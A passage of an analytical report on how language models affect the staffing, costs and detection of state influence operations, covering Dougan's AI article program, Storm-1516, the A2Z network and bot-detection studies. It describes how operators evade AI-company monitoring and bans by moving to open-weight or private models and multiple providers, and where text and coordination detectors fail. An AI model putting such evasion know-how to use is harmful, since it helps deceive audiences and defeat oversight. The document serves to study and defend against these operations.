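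These are small sums for a government. Musser estimated that the archives Twitter released for 2018 to 2021 contained about 5 million tweets from Russian operations. At 44 cents each, they would have cost $2.2 million to write, less than a fifth of what Project Lakhta spent in 2017 alone. The true cost was higher, because the archives are very incomplete and Musser leaves out the upkeep of fake accounts, which can cost more than the writing.

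### What has aged since 2023

Musser expected most operations to keep a human reviewer, but the Moldovan comment bots and the campaigns that US officials described in September 2026 apparently ran without one. The 25% threshold also matters less than it did, since even GPT-3 easily exceeded it in Goldstein and colleagues' experiment.

The values for α, from 2 to 10, come from studies of programmers using AI to complete code. Checking a tweet may be faster than checking code if the tweet is in the reviewer's own language, but slower or pointless if the reviewer reads the language badly.

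The fees are 2023 prices for posts of about 40 tokens, the pieces of words that companies charge for. They were so low compared with wages that a price change would hardly affect the results for single posts. Price matters more for AI agents, which read far more than they write. At the price Musser used for GPT-4, an agent that read 5,000 tokens of other people's posts and its own notes before each comment would have cost 30 cents a comment, not far below the human average. An operator who runs a small open-weight model on their own computer pays for hardware and electricity instead of fees.

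Open-weight models also limit how much AI companies can raise propagandists' costs. Musser assumed that when a company closes an operator's account, the operator loses half an hour to two hours of work setting up another. If the operator's only alternative was to write by hand, the operator would have no reason to use the company's model once the company caught about 4% of the operator's outputs. But if the operator could switch to an open-weight model that was 90% as reliable, even the best monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign.

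### A worked example

A simplified example with invented figures shows how a saving on writing affects the whole staff. Suppose that a troll factory pays w = $5 an hour. An employee can write h = 5 posts an hour or review r = 25 drafts an hour, and a share p = 0.5 of the drafts are usable. Ignoring the model's fees:

- a human-written post costs w/h = 5/5 = $1.00;
- a reviewed post costs (w/r)/p = (5/25)/0.5 = $0.40.

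Reviewing is cheaper than writing when (w/r)/p is less than w/h, or equivalently when p is greater than h/r. Here h/r is 0.2, so the two break even when one draft in five is usable. The wage cancels out, so low pay does not protect the writers' jobs. A troll factory in a poor country breaks even at the same point as one in a rich country, though it saves less money per post.

In this example, reviewing cuts the hours spent on writing by 60%. If writing took up 40% of all staff hours, total hours fall by 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%, provided that the factory publishes as much as before. A factory with 100 employees would then need 76. Even if a better model made 90% of drafts usable, the factory would need about 69 people, because 60 of them do no writing.

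Managers may prefer to publish more. The table shows what happens to the 100 employees under different choices.

| What the factory does | Writers or reviewers | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes everything by hand | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Reviews drafts, same output | 16 | 60 | 76 |
| Posts without review, same output | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Reviews drafts and adds a second language | 32 | 90 | 122 |
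| Reviews drafts, 2.5 times the output | 40 | 150 | 190 |

The row for a second language assumes that the new language needs as many reviewers as the original and half as many other staff, because the two can share managers and technicians. The last row assumes that all other work grows in proportion to output, as it might if people still ran every account. Without a model, the factory would have needed 170 people for two languages and 250 for 2.5 times the output. The model therefore saves labour in every case, but in the last two rows the factory ends up with more employees than it started with, which economists call a rebound effect.

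Real operations have chosen to produce more. DCWeekly, for example, more than doubled its output with a language model. The Social Design Agency planned about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, partly to influence search engines and AI models, according to a summary of a Bloomberg report by the Ukrainian outlet Babel. At five pages a day, one writer would need about 180 years of work to produce them. No manager would have hired people for that, so using a model to write the pages doesn't replace any staff.

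The example also assumes that people still run the accounts. If AI agents did that work too, the numbers in the "everyone else" column would fall and most of the rebound would disappear.

### One man's 45 news sites

John Mark Dougan, the founder of DCWeekly, is a former Florida sheriff's deputy who moved to Russia in 2016. He is widely thought to have shaped Storm-1516. On 10 November 2026, hackers published files from his computers. The German investigative newsroom Correctiv and The Insider had seen them in advance.

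According to *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (Bernhard 2026), the anonymous source who gave Correctiv access to the files said they were incomplete. Reporters compared samples with other data where they could, and one person confirmed having sent Dougan an email that appears in the files. These checks make it unlikely that the whole set was forged, but they don't authenticate every message.

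The money for the fake websites came from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank that Valery Korovin runs and the nationalist philosopher Alexander Dugin co-founded. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* (Hock, 2026) reports that in 2022 and 2023 Yuri Khoroshevsky, an associate of Dougan's at the centre, regularly sent Dougan proof of payments for running the sites. One receipt from August 2022 was for 108,000 roubles, less than €2,000, according to *CORRECTIV* (2026), a review of the investigation by the German fact-checking site Faktenfackel. In 2025 Dougan complained about a budget of roughly $3,000 a month.

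Khoroshevsky reportedly belongs to Unit 29155 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Faktenfackel points out that the leak doesn't prove this and that Correctiv relied on an earlier Washington Post report for the claim. Dougan told Correctiv that he was an adviser to the centre, had received no money for running DCWeekly, and had never taken money from anyone called Yuri.

Dougan's main tool was a program he had developed that used AI to produce articles in bulk. It generated more than 20,000 articles for 45 fake news sites, according to Raw Story's *'Now we have the receipts'* (2026), which summarises a Toronto Star column by Justin Ling. Some of the sites posed as local American newspapers, and others published in French, Ukrainian or Swahili. In his stored instructions, Dougan told the models to write as a "pro-Russian journalist" and to make the text read as though a person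 had written it.

One writer producing five articles a day would have needed about 18 years to write 20,000. Dougan's monthly budget would have paid about four employees at Ludmila Savchuk's 2015 wage, with nothing left for servers, and they would have needed four and a half years. The program did the work of a writing staff that Dougan couldn't have afforded.

The number of articles is less remarkable than it sounds, because DCWeekly alone published more in about eight months of 2023, and its operators copied other outlets for most of that time. But a language model can also work in languages that Dougan doesn't know. By September 2025, the security company Recorded Future (2025), which calls the network CopyCop, had counted more than 300 new sites that year, including the network's first in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. The company thinks Dougan very likely ran them, with support from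 Korovin's centre and the GRU. Since the leaked program supplied only 45 sites, some of the others may have relied on different tools or had very little content.

### Who else Dougan needed

Dougan ran the operation with others. According to Bernhard, Korovin gathered his team in a Moscow office every few weeks to plan what to do next. Khoroshevsky passed on requests as well as receipts. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) reports that in May 2022 he asked Dougan to share two links on his Telegram channel, one of them to a channel with fewer than 1,000 subscribers, and that Dougan did so at once. In November 2024 a contact saved as "Vlad FSB" suggested working on Germany, France, Poland and Britain, and mentioned the coming German election. Correctiv found no concrete evidence in the files that Dougan was involved in that election, and he denies that he was.

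Storm-1516 also relied on a network of influencers to spread its stories, and they sometimes gave it a large audience, according to Hock. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) names the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an organisation linked to Yevgeny Prigozhin, as another possible source of content. It also cites Ukrainian intelligence as saying that Unit 29155 paid for the servers and AI tools. If so, the operation cost more than Dougan's $3,000 a month, even before counting the salaries of the officers who dealt with him.

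Meduza adds that Storm-1516 produced fake stories twice as fast in early 2026 as a year earlier. Nobody has published how many people worked on the stories in either period, so the increase could come from better tools, more staff or both.

Relying on one man and his software saves on wages but makes the operation fragile. By 2026 Dougan was complaining about his earnings and the Kremlin's internet restrictions, and threatening to leave for Belarus. Lyndell concludes that Dougan did most of his work for virtually no money. A troll factory can replace an unhappy comment writer within days, but Korovin would have had more trouble replacing Dougan, who built the program. The hack of Dougan's computers also exposed several years of correspondence with the people who paid and directed him.

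### What the headcounts can show

Dougan's case shows that an operation can produce thousands of articles without hiring writers, but not that an established troll factory has dismissed any. Direct evidence of dismissals would be payrolls from before and after the factory adopted language models, a record of layoffs, or job advertisements for people to check drafts rather than write them.

The known headcounts don't show whether staff numbers rose or fell, because each describes a different organisation at a single moment. Lyndell's figure of "hundreds" for the Doppelgänger team in October 2026 covers everyone the Presidential Administration oversaw, so it doesn't show that the Social Design Agency had grown from the hundred or so employees in its 2024 files. The Chinese official who claimed 300 operators in one province gave no earlier figure.

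The Social Design Agency staff whom Britain sanctioned in May 2026 still included writers and translators, which suggests that the writing work had not disappeared. But job titles don't show how people spend their time, and a translator may now mostly correct a model's translations.

The agency would need about 19 writers to meet its 2026 target of about 2,000 texts a month, if each wrote five texts a day for 21 working days. If reviewing took 60% less time than writing, as in the worked example, eight people could do the work. Even if the agency cut all 11 of the other jobs, it would lose only about a tenth of its 2024 staff, and an outsider would struggle to notice the change among ordinary departures and new projects.

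Managers may also have little reason to cut jobs. Musser suggests that a bureaucracy that rewards departments for their size would discourage them from adopting language models at all, whereas a private contractor keeps whatever it saves. But a contractor that bills its client per employee would lose money by cutting staff, unless it hid the cuts. Musser found no clear evidence that any major propaganda organisation has incentives to stay large, but a provincial police unit in China seems more likely to have them than an Israeli start-up.

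Russia is not obviously trying to save money on propaganda. It planned to spend $1.77 billion on state media in 2026, including a record $388 million for RT, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s biggest disinformation machine isn’t RT* (2025). That money goes to openly state-run outlets, so it isn't evidence of what happened to troll factories' payrolls. But it suggests that the Kremlin has reasons other than cost to adopt AI, such as speed and the ability to write in foreign languages.

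### The Yandex outage

Between 8 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones shut down two data centres belonging to Yandex, the Russian search and cloud company, and partly disabled a third. More than 80 of its cloud services failed, including access to its language model, YandexGPT. Over the same four days, people on several platforms reported that hostile comments had almost stopped, and many people took this as proof that pro-Kremlin commenters were mostly software.

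The most detailed report came from Kelli Klymenko, an artist whose two Facebook pages have more than 286,000 followers. She said that a post supporting Ukraine usually drew 50 to 75 hostile accounts but that her two latest posts had drawn three. The former chess champion Garry Kasparov noticed a similar drop on X. Novaknown's *All Quiet on the Right Wing* (2026), a blog post that collected these reports, concluded that the commenters had been "running on Russian infrastructure".

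That may be true of some, but the reports are anecdotes. People who had heard about the strikes were looking for a change, and those who saw none had less reason to post. Two posts are a small sample, and Facebook may have shown them to a different audience. Klymenko said her reach had recovered in the same few days, after months of what she believed was coordinated reporting of her pages. Novaknown itself rejected the most widely shared statistic, a Cloudflare figure for automated traffic, because it did not measure comments. Novaknown also left out a politician's unsourced chart of pro-AfD activity.

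Better evidence would be daily counts for a fixed set of suspected accounts from before, during and after the outage, like those DFRLab compiled for Telegram in occupied Ukraine. A sharp drop followed by a recovery when the servers came back would show that the accounts depended on Yandex, but not whether a program or an employee ran them. The outage also disrupted payment and navigation apps across Russia, and it would have stopped paid commenters from posting if they managed their accounts through Yandex's cloud.

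## What investigators can and cannot see

The reports from the Yandex outage were unusually weak evidence, but all evidence about influence operations has gaps. AI companies read prompts, platforms watch accounts, leaks expose internal files, and academics mostly test public text. Each method finds some kinds of operation more easily than others, so the source of the evidence affects whether language models appear to replace staff or assist them.

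### Prompts, accounts and files

An AI company can see how operators use its models, including for office work that never appears online. In September 2026 Anthropic described a Russian-speaking user in Bangui, Central African Republic, who supplied a local radio station with pro-Russian stories. The user had Claude write staff contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operation also scored employees' articles and asked Claude whom to keep or dismiss.

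Evidence from prompts tends to suggest that models assist staff rather than replace them, because most of it comes from people typing requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) concluded that operators were adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. By then the company had reported more than 40 networks, including scammers and hackers, but all of them had used its own service.

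A hosted model can also write without a person typing each request. One operator in Bangladesh used a program that asked Claude for fabricated news in batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. A second program queued the finished videos on YouTube. The operator used 29 Claude accounts and generated about 300 false stories in support of the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. The model was clearly doing a writing staff's job. Anthropic could see this, but could not identify all the channels that published the material.

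An AI company cannot see what happens to text after it leaves the service. Anthropic also interrupts some operations before they have built an audience, so their low ratings on the Breakout Scale partly reflect early bans. OpenAI once rated "Stop News", a Russian operation apparently run by a marketing company, too high. It put the operation in Category Three because several British websites seemed to be its partners. VIGINUM, a French agency that tracks foreign interference online, and independent researchers then found that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had added articles without the sites' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the rating to Category Two.

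Platforms can see when an account opened, where it logs in from and how many people view its posts. They can rarely tell which model wrote a comment or whether a person read it before it was posted. Researchers often use the accounts that platforms remove as examples of known manipulation. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) point out in *TeleTwin* that such data are incomplete and biased towards what platforms already know how to find. Accounts that behave like crude bots are probably overrepresented.

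Leaks can include staff lists, invoices and instructions, so they come closest to showing who did the work. But they are often years old when they appear, and managers wrote much of the material to impress clients. The Social Design Agency's 2024 files mention AI once, while GoLaxy's describe personas that can do almost everything. Neither set reliably shows how much of the work software had taken over.

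### One operator, two AI companies

OpenAI's *Operation “A2Z”* (2024) describes a network that seems to have worked for paying clients. OpenAI named the network after Azerbaijan, whose government it often praised. The operators used OpenAI's models to invent personas, analyse other people's posts, and draft and proofread replies in many languages. OpenAI found about 150 accounts on X and Facebook. The most popular account it identified on X had 222 followers.

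OpenAI thought an operation of this size would previously have needed a large team of trolls. It also found that relying on a model made the operation fragile. After OpenAI banned the operators in early June 2024, the accounts it had identified stopped posting through the European, British and French elections. Some resumed in late August. A few of the new posts looked machine-written, but OpenAI's models had not produced them.

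In October 2025 OpenAI reported that the same actor was linked to the influence-for-hire network Anthropic had exposed earlier that year. Anthropic had found that Claude chose what each persona in that network did. Both networks promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business. The actor may have switched to Claude after the ban, or may have used models from several companies all along.

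The ban therefore kept the actor inactive on those accounts for nearly three months but did not shut it down. Anyone counting published cases would have counted two operations instead of one. Claude's role looks larger than the earlier model's, which could mean that the actor had automated more of the work or that Anthropic could see more of it. OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic had published details. If the actor had moved to an open-weight model on its own server, no second company would have published any.

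### Models that run in private

Investigators can see least of the operations that run on private models, which are likely to include the most automated ones. An operator who wants hundreds of agents to open accounts and post unattended has good reason to avoid a company that reads prompts and bans customers. The September 2026 campaigns, for example, ran on open-weight models, according to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps*.

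An example with invented figures shows how much this could distort the public record. Suppose that people prompting hosted models run 60 of 100 operations, and agents on private models run the other 40. If investigators expose half of the operations on hosted models and one in twenty of those on private models, the public will hear about 30 operations run by people and two run by agents. Agents will seem to run about 6% of operations when they actually run 40%. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so a count of published cases can't show how often models replace staff.

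A campaign that uses a private model may still have human operators. The Chinese official who planned the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, for example, described operators working alongside locally run models.

Sellers also have a reason to exaggerate how automated their systems are. BBS, the Istanbul company behind the fake Malaysian accounts, advertised its platform as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem", according to Anthropic. A client would struggle to check how much of such a system works by itself, because the client would see only the results, even if staff had corrected them. Without more evidence, investigators may be unable to tell a highly automated operation from an ordinary office that overstates its technology.

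### Whether people can tell

Investigators who have only public text must judge from the writing whether a person or an AI produced it, and people are bad at this. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 786 people worked in groups of three by text chat without being told that some teammates were AI agents. When asked afterwards, they labelled 31.7% of the agents and 27.6% of the humans as AI, a difference too small to rule out guessing. They tended to suspect teammates who seemed quick, fluent or scripted, but these impressions were a poor way to tell agents from humans.

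A classifier that used the same conversations did far better, with an AUC of 0.983. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen AI agent a higher score than a randomly chosen human, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. In groups of two humans and one agent, the classifier identified the agent 95% of the time. But it had whole conversations and had been trained on agents of the same design. An investigator looking at a one-line comment from an unknown model has neither advantage.

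*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) seems to contradict the finding about people, since its participants, who knew that they were looking for machines, were right 72% of the time. However, only half of those they labelled human were human, and they recognised 66% of the humans. If all three figures cover the same judgments, about 28% of the chat partners were human, so answering "AI" every time would also have been right 72% of the time. The participants did have some ability, since they mistook only about a quarter of the agents for humans. Warning people probably helps, but readers of a comment section rarely get a warning.

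Readers struggle to identify machine-written text even when it is longer. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news articles from 1,054 people, who could not reliably distinguish human writing from that of six models, even small open-weight ones. Accuracy fell after about 30 articles in a row, which would matter for moderators, but few people can have contributed to that result because the average participant judged only about two articles. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), seeing more of a Reddit-style discussion did not significantly help participants tell whether a model had generated it.

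### What a classifier's errors mean

Classifiers also do fairly well on text from social media. For *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), researchers had models imitate users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. Their classifier was right at least 85% of the time with every model, compared with 50% for guessing.

A classifier that is 85% accurate can still be wrong about most of the comments it flags, because people write most comments on most subjects. Suppose that a model wrote 100 of 10,000 comments and that the classifier is right about 85% of each kind. It will catch 85 of the machine-written comments and wrongly flag 1,485 human ones, so only about one flagged comment in 18 will be machine-written.

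A stricter threshold reduces false positives but misses more machine-written text. In *DetectRL-X* (2026), the scores of two detectors, GECScore and Binoculars, fell by 12.7% and 14% when the test required few false positives. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) reports that a single threshold gave very different false-positive rates for different types of short text, and recommends that no decision about a person rest on such a detector alone. This is sensible advice for platforms, which could otherwise close someone's account because a detector mistook their second-language writing for machine text.

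Even a perfect detector of AI-generated text would not show whether a model had replaced anyone, because it would flag both comments that an employee had checked and corrected and comments that nobody had read.

### Accounts and coordination

An account's history can be a better guide to whether it is a bot than the wording of its posts. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, compared the two on 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. A classifier that used mainly account age, follower counts and similar details reached an AUC of 0.977, against 0.830 for one that used text. Combining both gave 0.981. When Katyal altered the bots' posts to look more human, the text classifier got worse, while the account-history classifier barely changed.

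The test was easy, though. Twitter had verified 46% of the human accounts and only 1% of the bots, so the classifier was largely separating prominent people from obscure programs. The text classifier used only a short biography and one post per account. The data also predate LLM-run accounts, and Katyal simulated the rewriting with simple rules instead of a model.

Coordination is a promising signal because an operation's accounts all have to push the client's message, even if a model words every post differently. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) argues that each message can look natural while the influence appears only in the overall pattern.

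Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested this with campaigns in which they knew which channels were involved. They took real messages from up to 195 Telegram channels about the wars involving Israel, Gaza and Iran, and added invented channels with model-written messages promoting fictional claims. None of the invented material appeared on Telegram. One detector looked for channels that posted messages with unusually similar meanings.

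The detector found every loud campaign, including those split between English and Russian. When set to catch 80% of a campaign's channels, it wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of ordinary ones. For the hardest of the quiet campaigns, catching 80% meant wrongly flagging 16.6% of ordinary channels. In a sample of this size, it would flag roughly 30 ordinary channels along with eight from the campaign.

The errors were also uneven across political groups. For that campaign, the detector flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Some of these groups were small, but a platform that acted on such results would silence some political communities more than others. Channels that relay the same news agency naturally resemble each other. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) also warns that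 not all coordination is manipulation.

The researchers then repeated the test in a simulation where a model also wrote the ordinary channels' posts. Every detector failed, because the simulated channels were about 40 times more alike than the real ones. If ordinary users write more of their posts with language models, real campaigns may become harder to detect for the same reason.

Coordination among accounts is better evidence that an operation exists than of how it works. A hundred accounts that promote the same claim may be the work of one program or of an office full of employees.

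### Who is still looking

Most of this research depends on data that platforms control. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risk of manipulation every year and give approved researchers access to data. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* points out that no US law requires comparable access. In October 2025 members of Congress had to write to the platforms to ask how many bots were on them. AI companies' reports have provided some of the missing information, but the companies choose which cases to publish.

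The US government has also been withdrawing from efforts to track foreign influence campaigns. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, and that April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) described a wider retreat from exposing influence campaigns. *The Last Undefended Perimeter*, a 2026 commentary in The Cipher Brief, found that nothing had replaced the federal bodies that had tracked these campaigns.

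These cuts affect AI companies' reports less than other evidence, because a company can report on its own customers without help from the FBI. Officials were among the main sources for the September 2026 campaigns, which no AI company could have found in its logs. With fewer officials looking, cases of people typing into chatbots may make up an even larger share of the public record.

### Matching defences to jobs

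Bans and refusals work best when an operation can't write without a particular company's model, and A2Z's silence in the summer of 2024 is the best example. Refusals can also prevent specific harms. When the operation in Bangui wanted to provoke action by the security forces, Claude refused to name real people as militants, and the user turned to anonymous sources instead. But the campaign against Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it, and any operator with a capable open-weight model can ignore bans and refusals.

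Bans also limit what investigators can see. If a banned operator switches to a private model, the company can no longer read the operator's prompts. It may therefore learn more by observing a low-reach operation for a while before closing its accounts, though that would be hard to justify if the operation was harassing someone.

If account upkeep limits an operation, platforms can make accounts harder to obtain. A check that added €5 per account would have raised the estimated cost of IntelEye's 10,000 accounts from at most €1,200 to more than €50,000, while an honest user would pay €5 once. But payment alone doesn't prove identity, and some of A2Z's accounts on X had paid verification. Requiring identity documents would be stricter but could endanger dissidents who depend on anonymity. It also wouldn't have stopped Moldova's paid recruits, who posted from their own accounts.

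California and several other US states require automated accounts to identify themselves. Covert operators abroad are unlikely to comply, but the laws may give platforms and prosecutors grounds to act. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, including these.

Model bans and account checks do little against an operation that reaches people through an established outlet. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the material by radio, satellite or television. Banning a Russian broadcaster's employee from Claude slows that person's writing, but the broadcaster keeps its transmitters and listeners. Sanctions can restrict the broadcaster's money and foreign partners, but they work less well on a station like the one in Bangui, which supports the local government and is unlikely to lose its licence.

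Editorial checks are useful against operations such as Bogus Bylines, which needed real publications to accept invented journalists. Front organisations are better countered by exposure, because editors and job applicants can then search for the organisation's name. An investigation that starts with prompts can lead to such a front. OpenAI, for example, traced AI-written social media posts to the International Burke Institute's website. Exposure can also deprive an operation of staff. Some of the researchers "Mia Clark" hired may leave now that they can find out who employed them.
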